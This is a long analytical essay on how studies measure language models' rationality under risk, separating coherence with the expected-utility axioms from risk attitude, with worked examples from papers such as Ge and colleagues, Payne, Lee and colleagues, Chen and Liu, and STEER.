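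When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with expected-value maximisation and 0.61 with the choices people actually made. Those actual choices had a correlation of 0.48 with expected-value maximisation. Without step-by-step reasoning, the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and expected-value maximisation was 0.28. Predictions of what monkeys would choose were closer to people's actual choices than predictions of what humans would choose.

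The study checks GPT-4o's predictions against the choices people made, so its finding that the predictions were wrong holds whether or not maximising expected value is rational. GPT-4o predicted that people would follow the average payoff much more often than they do. This doesn't support the claim that it assumes people are "more rational" than they are, since some of the choices it failed to predict may have come from people with coherent, risk-averse preferences.

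The ambiguity of "rational" matters more when Liu and colleagues connect this result to a second experiment, in which models and people saw someone choose one of several sets of objects and inferred what that person liked. GPT-4o's inferences correlated with people's at 0.97, and Liu and colleagues conclude that models and people both assume that others act rationally. But acting rationally here means choosing what one likes best, whereas in the first experiment it means maximising expected dollars. Someone can assume that others choose what they like best without assuming that they are risk-neutral.

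The paper also says it replicates Chen and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5 makes economically rational decisions. Chen and colleagues tested whether the model's choices were consistent with maximising some utility function. Agreement with expected value is a different property, so a high score for that agreement can't replicate their finding.

### Where the score assumes risk neutrality

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) builds the assumption that a rational agent maximises expected payoff into its measure of rationality. It compares 20 reasoning and conversational language models with 360 people in the United States, and judges them all against "economicus", a simulated chooser that always takes the option with the higher expected payoff. The paper states that economicus is risk-neutral, but also treats it as the model of a rational agent. It calls a language model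 more rational the more closely its choices correlate with those of economicus.

The questions used three pairs of options, each presented both as gains and as losses. Some prompts stated the payoffs and probabilities, while others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. Ge and colleagues also varied the order of the options and whether the model had to explain its choice. Each model answered each of 324 prompts ten times. The prompts set no goal, and human participants were told to choose the option they preferred.

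Three leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with economicus. The correlations were below 0.5 for the leading conversational models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.14 for people. Ge and colleagues describe the conversational models as "significantly less rational".

The three gain questions show what this comparison can establish:

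| Choice | Expected values | Economicus takes | The √x chooser takes | Exponent at which xᵃ switches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 at 0.33 or 96 at 0.34 | 33.00 or 32.64 | 100 at 0.33 | 96 at 0.34 | 0.73 |
| 5,000 at 0.80 or 3,500 for sure | 4,000 or 3,500 | 5,000 at 0.80 | 3,500 for sure | 0.63 |
| 7 at 0.10 or 4 at 0.20 | 0.70 or 0.80 | 4 at 0.20 | 4 at 0.20 | 1.24 |

The √x chooser satisfies every axiom but agrees with economicus only once in three. The last column gives the exponent at which a chooser with utility xᵃ finds the two options equally good. For the first question, this happens when

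0.33 × 100ᵃ = 0.34 × 96ᵃ

which gives a = log(0.34/0.33) / log(100/96), or about 0.73. Above that exponent the chooser takes the larger prize, and below it the smaller one. A chooser with any exponent from 0.74 to 1.23 agrees with economicus on all three questions. A perfect match therefore doesn't establish risk neutrality either.

No combination of answers to these six questions can violate the axioms, because each of the 64 possible combinations fits some utility function that increases with money. Each question involves two prizes that appear in no other question. With u(0) set to 0, the first answer depends only on whether u(100)/u(96) is above or below 0.34/0.33, the second on whether u(5,000)/u(3,500) is above or below 1.25, and the third on whether u(7)/u(4) is above or below 2. An increasing utility function can have these ratios above or below their thresholds in any combination,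 and the same is true for the three loss questions.

Two extra questions would have changed this, because the first two pairs resemble single halves of pairs that Kahneman and Tversky used to test independence. The first is one of their questions, with prizes of 2,500 and 2,400, divided by 25. Both options include a 66% chance of nothing. Replacing that with a 66% chance of 96 gives the missing half:

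- 96 for sure
- a 33% chance of 100, a 66% chance of 96 and a 1% chance of nothing

The second question is half of a common-ratio pair. The missing half offers a choice between a 0.20 chance of 5,000 and a 0.25 chance of 3,500. In either pair, choosing the larger prize in one question and the smaller prize in the other would violate the independence axiom.

Ge and colleagues measure "frame consistency" by checking whether a model reverses its choice when gains become losses. By this measure, a model that prefers an 80% chance of winning 5,000 to a sure 3,500 should prefer a sure loss of 3,500 to an 80% chance of losing 5,000. A risk-neutral chooser would reverse in this way, but a cautious one may well take the sure option both times and be marked inconsistent.

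The table below applies the study's measures to three choosers that satisfy all four axioms, using the six questions with stated probabilities. The correlations are based on how often each chooser takes the first option listed in each pair.

| Utility of gaining or losing x | Answers that match economicus | Correlation with economicus | Frame consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | 6 of 6 | 1 | 1 |
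| √x for gains, and minus the square root of the loss for losses | 2 of 6 | −0.33 | 1 |
| −e^(−0.01x) | 4 of 6 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

The last chooser is extremely cautious but coherent, and it would fall among the "less rational" conversational models. The middle one is cautious about gains and takes risks to avoid losses, a pattern Kahneman and Tversky found in people, yet it gets the maximum score for frame consistency. This measure doesn't test whether wording affects choices, because winning 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different outcomes, not two descriptions of the same one.

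This may explain why, to the surprise of Ge and colleagues, gain and loss versions affected people less than they affected conversational models. People who are cautious about gains and take risks with losses would produce this result. So would a group that splits evenly in both versions, because the measure counts two 50–50 splits as perfectly consistent.

The benchmark is consistent with some plausible preferences. If the payoffs are in dollars, someone with $50,000 whose utility is the logarithm of total wealth would agree with economicus on all six questions. Ge and colleagues could have defended their answer key by specifying that kind of wealth or by asking for the highest expected payoff, but the prompts do neither. The abstract of the version published in July 2026 still refers to an "expected payoff maximizing rational agent model", and an appendix describes a model with linear utility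 and undistorted probabilities as one that "assumes Expected Utility".

### What the study of reasoning models does show

The results on option order don't depend on an answer key, because they compare a model's answers to the same question with the options swapped. Order strongly influenced the conversational models but had almost no effect on the reasoning models. A model that answered at random would also show little effect of order, but randomness can't explain this result, because the reasoning models also answered more consistently when Ge and colleagues repeated a prompt.

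Models had to give their choice alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. The required format made little difference to more than half of the reasoning models and considerably more to the conversational ones. A one-sentence explanation moved most models' choices closer to maximising expected value. Asking for a mathematical explanation often moved conversational models away from it again, perhaps because they had no training in mathematical reasoning and produced longer answers without better calculations.

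Ge and colleagues also compared the choices models made from stated probabilities with those they made from lists of past payoffs. Conversational models changed their choices between the two formats much more than the leading reasoning models did. These changes are harder to interpret as inconsistency, because the formats give different information. A coherent chooser can't tell from a list of 20 payoffs whether the chance of winning is 33% or 34%, so it could reasonably answer differently.

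The paper's fitted models of choice are its most helpful part for this question. Each has an exponent for the curvature of utility, a parameter for distorted probabilities, and two parameters for decisiveness, one for gains and one for losses. Decisiveness is how reliably a language model picks the option it values more.

With stated probabilities, the exponent was 0.81 to 0.87 for the three leading reasoning models and 0.79 to 0.93 for the four conversational ones, so the two groups hardly differed in curvature. The decisiveness parameters ranged from 711 to 1,000 for the reasoning models and from 27 to 244 for the conversational models, except for a value of 0.01 for GPT-4.1's choices about losses, which were almost random. By these estimates, much of the difference that the paper attributes to rationality is a difference in how randomly the models chose.

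The exponents are unreliable. The best fit for GPT-5.1 is 0.87, but its 95% interval runs from 1.28 to 1.35, which excludes the best fit. With suitable probability distortions, exponents of 0.87 and 1.33 produce the same answers to these few questions. The study therefore doesn't establish whether GPT-5.1 is slightly risk-averse or slightly risk-seeking, and Ge and colleagues warn against reading the parameters as precise estimates.

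Qwen2.5-Math-7B was much closer to Homo economicus than the conversational version of the same model. Training for mathematical reasoning therefore seems to make models choose by expected value more consistently. This fits the later finding that newer models increasingly calculate each option's expected value and choose the option with the highest.

### Where the conclusion goes too far

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025), all the options have the same expected value, so expected value can't be used to mark a choice right or wrong. The study gave five models seven scenarios about business, careers, sport and international crises. Each offered a sure 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point or a 25% chance of 2 points. One version of each scenario described the situation as an opportunity, and the other described it as a threat.

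Payne measured how much more risk a model took when facing the threat. This measure compares the model's answers with each other and doesn't assume risk neutrality. But he interprets the results by assuming that a mathematically rational chooser would be indifferent between the three options, and that any preference must therefore come from a bias. Only a chooser with linear utility has to be indifferent. The √x chooser prefers the sure 0.5 points, and someone who needs 2 points prefers the 25% chance.

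The largest effect came from a scenario set in a championship game with two minutes left. When the score was tied, models chose the sure half-point advantage 88.8% of the time. When their team trailed by 15 points, they chose the riskiest option 85.6% of the time. Payne treats this as the framing effect that prospect theory predicts, but the two situations differ in more than framing. A coach who only wants to win should take a certain lead in a tied game. At 15 points down, preventing a further half-point loss doesn't help the team win, while an all-out attack at least sounds like it could let them catch up. GPT-4o gave roughly this explanation.

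The career-change scenario has the same problem. Models chose a guaranteed job 87.2% of the time when their industry was collapsing and 41.6% of the time when they had a chance to advance. Payne calls this a reversal of prospect theory, but it could also be sensible caution from someone about to lose their income.

The border dispute is better evidence of a framing effect, because both versions begin with the same description of the crisis. Models chose to negotiate 67.5% of the time when the prompt presented the crisis as an opportunity and 25.2% of the time when the prompt presented it as a threat. But only the threat version includes a warning that the country will permanently lose territory if it doesn't act, so the two aren't quite equivalent.

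Payne then gave GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 the same choices in mathematical notation, and the framing effect disappeared. GPT-4o reported indifference in 196 of 200 trials and o3 in all 200. Payne concludes that they behave as "perfectly rational agents". But Payne defined the value of a change as equal to its size and asked for the action with the highest expected value. This amounted to instructing the models to be risk-neutral, so their answers show only that they can do the calculation.

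This also weakens Payne's explanation for the change, that the bias lies in the language of the scenarios. The mathematical version removed the story but also added a goal. To separate the two effects, a tester could keep the story and add the goal, or remove the story without specifying how much each point is worth.

When Payne required a single answer, both models took the sure option in every valid trial. He describes this as an aversion to variance that the models introduced themselves. But all three answers are equally good under the stated goal, so choosing the sure option is a harmless way to break a tie. Payne's results still show that a scenario's subject and wording can have a large effect on how much risk a model takes. He found no significant relationship between the size of that effect and how often models calculated the expected values.

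### A game that loses money

There is a stronger case for calling a model irrational when it keeps accepting bets that lose money on average. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a simulated slot machine, starting with $100. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so it lost 10% of the stake on average. The model could stop at any time.

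Stopping immediately maximises expected payoff. It is also the right choice for anyone who is risk-averse, because each bet lowers the expected payoff and adds risk. A model that knows the odds and still bets therefore can't be maximising any utility function that is linear or concave in money.

Playing can still satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Someone with utility x² would rather stake $100 than stop, because a 30% chance of $300 has an expected utility of 27,000 and a sure $100 has a utility of 10,000. Someone who urgently needs $300 would also play. A single $100 bet gives them a 30% chance of getting it, compared with about 8% for a series of $10 bets.

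The models' behaviour doesn't look much like either of these. When every bet had to be $10, they went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games, depending on the model. When they could bet anything from $5 to $100, the range was 5% to 72%. Lee and colleagues also compared fixed and variable bets with the same maximum. GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in 15% to 18% of games when it could choose its stake below a limit of $30, $50 or $70, and in at most 5% when it had to bet the limit each time. Even with a $70 limit, its average bet was only about $15 to $20, over 17 to 20 rounds. An agent that likes risk enough to accept these odds would usually prefer a few large bets, because over many small bets the total loss tends to be close to the expected loss.

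Two features of the study mean that the bankruptcies don't necessarily show irrationality. Some prompts withheld the odds, so the model couldn't work out that the game loses money, and the overall bankruptcy rates include these games. Other prompts asked the model to set its own target. Pursuing a target can justify risks that reduce the average payoff, so some extra bankruptcies are to be expected from a model that follows the prompt.

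Lee and colleagues examined targets more closely in an investment game, where each round offered a safe exit or one of three gambles that lost money on average. Asking models to set a goal raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, and the share of choices that went to the riskiest gamble from 26–32% to 38–42%. The riskiest and safest gambles had the same expected loss, so scoring by expected value would rate them equally. The safe exit was better than both on average, so declining it requires a liking for risk or a target.

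The models' behaviour also depended partly on the goal stated in the prompt. On the slot machine, telling models to maximise expected value narrowed the gap in bankruptcies between free and fixed betting for every model that had one, but telling them to maximise their final balance didn't.

The best evidence of incoherence in this study is that models raised their own targets during play. When only explicitly stated goals are counted, this happened in 25% to 37% of the investment games with a goal-setting prompt. An expected-utility maximiser that knows the odds can decide in advance what to do at every possible balance, and winning or losing a round gives it no reason to change that plan. A model that names a stopping point and then moves it has departed from its own plan, and a tester can see this without assuming anything about the model's attitude to risk.

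## Studies that leave the attitude to risk open

Some studies don't decide in advance how cautious a model should be. Instead, they ask whether any utility function fits its behaviour.

### Contradictions between purchases

Economists have long tested consumers this way. They vary the prices, record what each person buys, and check whether one ranking of the goods could explain all the purchases. Suppose a chooser twice spends $100 on two goods:

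| Prices of the two goods | Bundle bought | Cost | Cost of the other bundle at these prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 and $2 | 20 and 40 units | $100 | $80 |
| $2 and $1 | 40 and 20 units | $100 | $80 |

At the first prices, the chooser could have bought the second bundle and spent the remaining $20 on ten more units of the second good. If it prefers more to less, it must strictly prefer the first bundle to the second. The same reasoning at the second prices shows that it strictly prefers the second bundle to the first, and no utility function can represent both preferences.

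The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions like this, including those that appear only through a chain of purchases. If someone bought A when they could afford B, bought B when they could afford C, and so on down to Z, GARP requires that they never bought Z when A was strictly cheaper. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing, concave utility function over bundles fits all of them (Andrews, 2026, *Revealed Rationality*).

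The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious the contradictions are. A purchase counts as evidence that the chooser prefers the purchased bundle to another only if the other bundle cost at most a fraction e of the money spent. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear, so a consistent chooser scores 1. In the example, each rejected bundle cost 80% of what the chooser spent, so the index is 0.8.

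(An inconsistent chooser can occasionally score 1 as well. Suppose the second purchase had been 40 and 30 units, for $110. That bundle costs exactly $100 at the first prices, so the purchases still conflict, but lowering e even slightly removes the conflict. Andrews proves that such exact ties almost never happen if the tester draws the prices at random.)

In 2023, Yiting Chen, Tracy Xiao Liu and two colleagues ran this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model divided 100 points between two goods at varying prices. Depending on the version, the goods were two risky assets, an immediate and a later payment, money for the model and for someone else, or meat and tomatoes. Chen and Liu (2025), in *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT*, report that the model was more consistent than a representative sample of 347 Americans in all four versions, with an average index above 0.997 in each. The model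 also tolerated more risk than people did, but this had no effect on its index.

The model's index fell substantially when the prompt gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point, although the available purchases were the same. It also fell when the model had to pick from eleven bundles instead of dividing the points freely. People's scores fell much less.

### What a perfect index leaves out

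GARP does not depend on probabilities. Suppose the two goods are tickets that each pay $1, one kind if a fair coin lands heads and the other if it lands tails. A chooser spends all its money on heads tickets, whatever they cost. When heads tickets cost $2 and tails tickets cost $1, it spends $100 on an even chance of $50. This lottery is dominated, because the same money would have bought an even chance of $100. The chooser's index is still 1, because its purchases maximise the number of heads tickets.

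Passing the test is therefore a weaker condition than satisfying the VNM axioms. The test doesn't check the independence axiom, since it never compares a choice between two lotteries with a choice between mixtures of them. Someone who violates independence by switching on a common-ratio pair can still have a perfect index.

A model can get a perfect index without using the prices. If it always puts 50 points on each good, its purchases maximise the product of the two quantities. The model also buys less of a good when its price rises, which Chen and Liu's team used as a second check. GPT-3.5 may not have used such a rule, but a high index doesn't rule it out. Simulated random choosers scored lower, so the test can detect some kinds of inconsistency. Andrews suggests that the test would be stricter with more than two goods and more budgets, which are much easier to test on language models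 than on people.

He also proposes a stronger test, based on a 2015 theorem by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito. It asks whether one set of probabilities and one concave utility function over money can explain all the purchases. Suppose a chooser buys heads and tails tickets twice:

- With $100, when heads tickets cost $2 and tails tickets cost $1, it buys 40 heads and 20 tails.
- With $10, when heads tickets cost $1 and tails tickets cost $2, it buys 2 heads and 4 tails.

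These purchases satisfy GARP, because the chooser couldn't have afforded the larger bundle with $10. But they don't fit any consistent belief about the coin. If the first purchase is the best available, moving a little money from one kind of ticket to the other must make no difference:

P(heads) × u′(40) / 2 = P(tails) × u′(20)

Here u′ is the marginal utility of money. Since u is concave, u′(40) is at most u′(20), so the chooser must assign heads at least twice the probability of tails. By the same argument, the second purchase implies that it assigns tails at least twice the probability of heads.

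This test allows any degree of risk aversion but assumes the chooser isn't risk-seeking, so a coherent risk-seeker can fail it. It also allows any belief about the coin. The chooser that buys only heads tickets passes, because someone almost certain of heads would do the same. If the tester has told the model that the coin is fair, the test should fix the probability of heads at ½.

Andrews wrote in August 2026 that nobody appeared to have run such a test on a language model. He also warned that a model could pass it and still behave badly, because it could satisfy every axiom of subjective expected utility with a belief and a utility function that "could be terrible". The utility function might, for example, rank outcomes by how much money the user loses. He therefore recommended these tests as a supplement to other evaluations and training methods.

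### Estimating the utility function

Another approach is to work out a model's utility function from its choices. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) did this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* by offering models nine work contracts in a row. Each contract paid $1 if the model solved a Python problem and cost it $1 if it failed. For each one, the model stated its chance of success and chose whether to accept. If it accepted, it then saw the outcome. The researchers switched off reasoning so that models couldn't solve the problem before estimating their chances.

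Barkan and colleagues assumed only that utility rises with total profit. A coherent chooser then accepts a contract when its chance of success is above some threshold t, which can depend on its profit so far, w. At the threshold it is indifferent between accepting and declining:

t × u(w + 1) + (1 − t) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

This rearranges to

u(w + 1) − u(w) = [(1 − t) / t] × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

If the threshold is 50%, the next dollar is worth as much as the last one, and the model is risk-neutral. If it is 60%, the next dollar is worth two-thirds as much as the last. Repeating the calculation at every level of profit gives the whole utility function.

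A threshold rule matched most of each model's decisions, and every model's fitted utility function was risk-averse at every level of profit. The models also overestimated their chances of success. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models made approximately rational decisions based on bad estimates. A score based on expected value would have combined the quality of the decisions and the accuracy of the estimates in one number.

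The apparent risk aversion may come from the prompt, which told models to maximise profit but also to "decline any contract on which you're not confident you can succeed". A model that follows the second instruction will accept a contract only if it estimates a high chance of success, whatever its attitude to financial risk.

Rabin's calibration argument also applies. Suppose a model has a threshold of 60% at every level of profit, and let its next dollar be worth 1 unit of utility. All its future dollars together are then worth at most

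1 + ⅔ + (⅔)² + … = 3

Losing $2 would lower its utility by 1.5 + 2.25 = 3.75, so it would refuse to risk $2 on a coin toss, no matter how large the prize. A rule about confidence explains the threshold more plausibly than such an extreme attitude to money.

### Utility functions that fit too easily

Barkan and colleagues point out that all the fitted utility functions rise with profit, as rationality requires in this setting, but the method guarantees this result. It has a free parameter for every threshold, and for any threshold t between 0 and 1 the ratio (1 − t)/t is positive. Each extra dollar therefore adds some utility, so the fitted function cannot fall.

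The fit is a better test of whether the models used thresholds, since a model that accepted and declined contracts haphazardly would fit any threshold badly. But the researchers chose each threshold to match as many decisions as possible, then reported the share of those same decisions that it matched. If a model accepts 90% of contracts, a threshold of zero already matches 90% of its decisions.

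A tester who allows any increasing utility function will often find one that fits the model's answers. Such a function exists for each of the 64 possible combinations of answers to Ge and colleagues' six questions. To learn whether the function describes the model, the tester has to use it to predict choices that were not used to estimate it.

The contracts make this easy. Take a model with a 60% threshold at every level of profit, and suppose a new contract pays $2 for success and costs $2 for failure. The gain is worth 1 + ⅔ ≈ 1.67 units and the loss costs 3.75, so the model should now accept only if its chance of success is at least

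3.75 / (1.67 + 3.75) ≈ 69%

If the model still accepts at 62%, the fitted function is wrong. The model may just be following the rule "accept if at least 60% sure", which doesn't maximise any utility function of this kind.

Prediction also matters for whether a model has preferences at all. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) quotes the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman on the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. A utility function that could have explained any action fails this test because it predicts nothing.

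In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models pairs of investments, each with an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary). The models had far less freedom in this study because they had to answer A or B immediately. Buchanan and Foster read the internal scores for the two answers directly in seven open-weight models, and repeated the questions and counted the answers for five proprietary models.

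They assumed that the utility of a return of x% is x − βx². An investment with average return μ and standard deviation σ then has an expected utility of

μ − β(σ² + μ²)

A risk-neutral chooser has β = 0, and a positive β means risk aversion. All twelve models had positive values, from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 to 0.011 for Ministral 3. A chooser with β = 0.003 prefers a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30% to a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%, while one with β = 0.011 has the opposite preference.

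The formula used only two numbers, one for risk aversion and one for decisiveness, to account for hundreds of pairs, so it could easily have fitted poorly. It explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' internal scores, but it fitted the proprietary models less well, especially Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures measure the fit to the same pairs used to estimate the two numbers.

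In a further experiment, the researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have a particular β. With a target of 0.0045, they estimated β at 0.00456 from pairs that were not in the training data. This shows that their method can measure a preference that has the assumed shape.

The utility function x − βx² rises only up to x = 1/(2β) and then falls. For β = 0.011, it peaks at a return of about 45%, so a chooser with this function would prefer a return of 40% to one of 60%. Ministral 3 almost certainly doesn't have that preference, so the formula is best read as an approximation to how models trade average return against variability, and it is unreliable for large gains.

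The study also assumes some aversion to risk in one of its tests of rationality. All twelve models passed this test by preferring the investment with the higher average return and the lower standard deviation. The researchers describe this as respecting stochastic dominance, which is a stronger condition. A sure 11% has a higher average and a lower standard deviation than an even chance of 0% or 20%, but it doesn't dominate the gamble, which a coherent risk-seeker could choose. The researchers acknowledge this elsewhere in the paper.

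### Whether stated probabilities explain the choices

Barkan and colleagues relied on the probabilities that models stated, which may differ from the ones that guide their choices. As Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed more contracts, it cut its acceptance rate to about half, but its stated chances of success fell much less. Barkan and colleagues read this as a sign of high risk aversion. But suppose the model says 75% when it acts as if its chance were 50%. If it accepted only contracts with a stated chance of at least 75%, it would look very risk-averse even though it was choosing exactly as a risk-neutral agent does.

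*Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, looks for conditions under which a model's reported probabilities can't be the true beliefs of any rational agent. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, develop two such conditions without assuming a utility function. They gave models descriptions of patients. In one conversation the model stated the probability that a patient had a particular medical condition, and in another it diagnosed the medical condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

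One condition is that the stated probability must reflect all the information the model has about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of illness but diagnoses 20 of them as ill. If half of those 20 turn out to be ill, compared with a quarter of the other 80, the model's decisions use information missing from its stated probabilities. No utility function over diagnoses and illness can explain this, because each diagnosis would have the same expected utility for all 100 patients. Random variation in the model's choices can't explain it either, because it would be unrelated to which patients are ill.

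The other condition is that as the stated probability of illness rises, the model shifts towards actions that are relatively better when the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, some approximately rational agent with the stated beliefs would behave as the model does.

They tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. All sixteen combinations of model and task failed the first condition, though often by a small margin. Knowing the model's decision as well as its stated probability improved predictions of illness by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the others. The only clear violation of the second condition was by Llama on the fever cases.

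The first condition assumes that a wrong diagnosis has the same costs for every patient. A doctor might reasonably treat a frail patient at a 30% probability of illness but wait with an otherwise healthy patient at the same probability. If frail patients are also ill more often than the stated probabilities suggest, a model that reasons like this doctor could fail the condition. Yamin and colleagues make this assumption deliberately. If utility could depend on every detail of the patient, any set of decisions would fit some utility function, which is the same problem as with the contracts.

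Passing both conditions would still not show that the stated probabilities are right. If a model exaggerated all its probabilities by the same rule, patients with equal stated probabilities would still have equal true ones, and their order wouldn't change. The model would therefore pass, but a tester who relied on the stated probabilities would misjudge its attitude to risk. To check Barkan and colleagues' result, a tester could instead offer the model a choice between $1 if it solves the problem and a 70% chance of $1. Both options have the same prize, so a model that prefers more money should choose by probability alone, whatever its utility function.

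### Separate marks for separate assumptions

A benchmark can also include questions that assume risk neutrality, as long as it marks them separately. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) divides economic rationality into 64 abilities and has questions for 49 of them. Of the 14 models tested, GPT-4 Turbo did best. The answer keys follow the VNM axioms where those determine an answer, and in some other cases assume that utility is linear in money. Raman and colleagues say they chose this assumption for simplicity and that it isn't always right.

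One group of questions covers the axioms for choices between lotteries, and another is titled "risk neutral expected utility computations". A user who only wants to know about coherence can leave out the second group, but an overall score, such as GPT-4 Turbo's 63.6%, combines the two.

The separate marks also help to explain errors. GPT-4 Turbo did worst at choosing the option with the highest average when the options were medical treatments. Raman and colleagues found that these answers were noisier but did not lean consistently towards caution or risk, whereas a coherent but cautious chooser would have erred in one direction.

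Each STEER question is multiple choice, with exactly one correct answer. A question about transitivity can have a single correct answer only if it states the first two preferences, for example that someone prefers A to B and B to C. Answering correctly shows that a model can apply the axiom to those preferences, but not that the model's own choices are free of cycles.

The benchmark's description of "independence over lotteries" is misleading. It says that if someone prefers A to B, introducing a third lottery C should not change this preference. That principle is usually called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it concerns which options are available. The VNM independence axiom concerns a different case, in which a tester mixes both A and B with C, so that the chooser may get C whichever option it picks.

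Neither principle implies the other. A chooser that follows Buchak's theory scores each lottery separately, so adding a third lottery never changes how it ranks the first two. But it can reverse its preference between two lotteries when their chances of winning are scaled down by the same factor (a common-ratio pair), which violates the VNM independence axiom. Conversely, a chooser might follow expected utility whenever there are two options but pick the middle-priced one whenever there are three.

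Buchanan and Foster tested the menu principle by adding a third investment that was worse than both of the others and measuring how much the odds between the original two changed. The twelve models scored between 0.12 and 0.92, where 1 means no change. In a single comparison, a score of 0.12 means that the odds changed by a factor of about 15. But a model that goes from 1,000-to-1 in favour of an investment to 65-to-1 will still nearly always choose it. The researchers conclude that the models' rankings were fairly stable but the strength of their preferences was not.

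The questions about the certainty effect are probably the part of STEER closest to the VNM independence axiom. The certainty effect is Kahneman and Tversky's name for the extra weight people give to sure outcomes, which they use to explain why people switch on common-ratio pairs. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.08 on the STEER questions, where random guessing scores 0 and the maximum is 1. Its score rose to 0.51 when Raman and colleagues asked it to explain its reasoning.

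## How to design a test that separates the two

A tester can use one set of gambles to measure both how cautious a model is and whether its choices are consistent, by scoring the two separately. Most of the work is in choosing the gambles and telling contradictions from noise.

### Decide what to measure

A test can measure success at a stated goal, coherence, or attitude to risk. To measure success at a goal, the tester states the goal in the prompt ("Choose the option with the higher expected payoff") and marks the answers against it. To measure coherence or attitude to risk, the tester gives no goal and asks which option the model prefers.

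The prompt should still specify whom the model is choosing for, because a model can be cautious as a pension manager and bold as a poker player without being incoherent. Andrews recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions and checking coherence only within the batch.

Giving a model a goal weakens a coherence test. In their items on continuity and independence, Tak and colleagues told models to maximise monetary gain, so a model could pass both kinds of item just by calculating expected values. Its choices might still be inconsistent when it is given no goal.

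### Choose gambles that tell utility functions apart

Many gambles can't distinguish a straight utility function from a curved one. Suppose the choice is between a sure $40 and a chance p of $100. A chooser with utility xᵃ finds them equally good when 40ᵃ = p × 100ᵃ, which gives

a = log(1/p) / log(100/40)

Choosers with a lower exponent take the $40, and those with a higher one take the gamble.

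| Chance of $100 | Expected value | Exponent at which choosers switch | Risk-neutral chooser | √x chooser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | $70 | 0.39 | gamble | gamble |
| 50% | $50 | 0.76 | gamble | $40 |
| 41% | $41 | 0.97 | gamble | $40 |
| 30% | $30 | 1.31 | $40 | $40 |

If every item were like the first row, the √x chooser would get full marks for maximising expected value. The 41% item detects even slight risk aversion, and the 30% item detects strong risk-seeking. Together, the four items place a model in one of five bands.

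### Find certainty equivalents with a ladder

A ladder of sure amounts measures risk attitude more precisely:

1. Fix one gamble, such as an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing.
2. Offer it against a range of sure amounts, each in a separate conversation so that the model can't use the range as a guide.
3. Repeat each question many times, with the sure amount first in half of the calls.
4. Find the amount at which the model takes the sure option half of the time.

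For the last step, Mikaelson and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the share of sure choices:

P(model takes sure amount s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁s)))

This equals ½ when s = −b₀/b₁, which is the estimated certainty equivalent.

The distance between rungs limits how precisely the test can locate a model's switch point. Several models that scored 9.50 on the whole-token ladder had a 95% interval from 9.02 to 9.98, because repeating the questions can't show where between two rungs the switch occurs. A chooser with utility xᵃ has a certainty equivalent of 20 × (½)^(1/a) for this gamble, so any exponent from 0.87 to 1 would fit that interval.

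The remedy is a second, finer ladder of sure amounts around the point where the model switches. It should skip the expected value itself, because an expected-value maximiser could choose either option there. If a model prefers the gamble to a sure 9.9 tokens but prefers a sure 10.1 to the gamble, its exponent is between 0.99 and 1.01. If tokens can't be divided, an even chance of 200 tokens with sure amounts of 99 and 101 gives the same precision.

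Some models have no certainty equivalent. If a model prefers a sure 8 tokens to the gamble but the gamble to a sure 11, its preferences are contradictory, assuming that it prefers more tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues excluded conditions in which the choice curve failed their quality checks, including 16 among the older models and 6 among the newer ones in their comparison of generations. Excluding them makes sense when measuring caution, but a coherence test should count any real contradictions among them.

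Ladders for several gambles can also test independence. Set u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1. The certainty equivalent of a 50% chance of $100 then has a utility of 0.5. A 50% chance of *that* amount has an expected utility of 0.25, so it must be worth exactly as much as a 25% chance of $100. This holds for any utility function:

| Chooser | 50% chance of $100 | 50% chance of that amount | 25% chance of $100 |
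| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-neutral | $50 | $25 | $25 |
| Utility √x | $25 | $6.25 | $6.25 |
| Buchak's rule, with u(x) = x and r(p) = (p + p²)/2 | $37.50 | $14.06 | $15.63 |

The last chooser violates independence, but a ladder with $5 steps would miss the $1.57 gap.

### Add tests that any fixed utility function must pass

The following tests compare a model's answers with one another. The last column shows how often a chooser that answers every question at random would contradict itself.

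| Test | Example | What counts as a contradiction | Random chooser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common-ratio pair | 50 for sure or 100 at 0.60, then 50 at 0.10 or 100 at 0.06 | Taking the 50 once and the 100 once | 50% |
| Cycle | Three lotteries in which the prize rises as the chance falls, compared two at a time | Each lottery wins one comparison and loses one | 25% |
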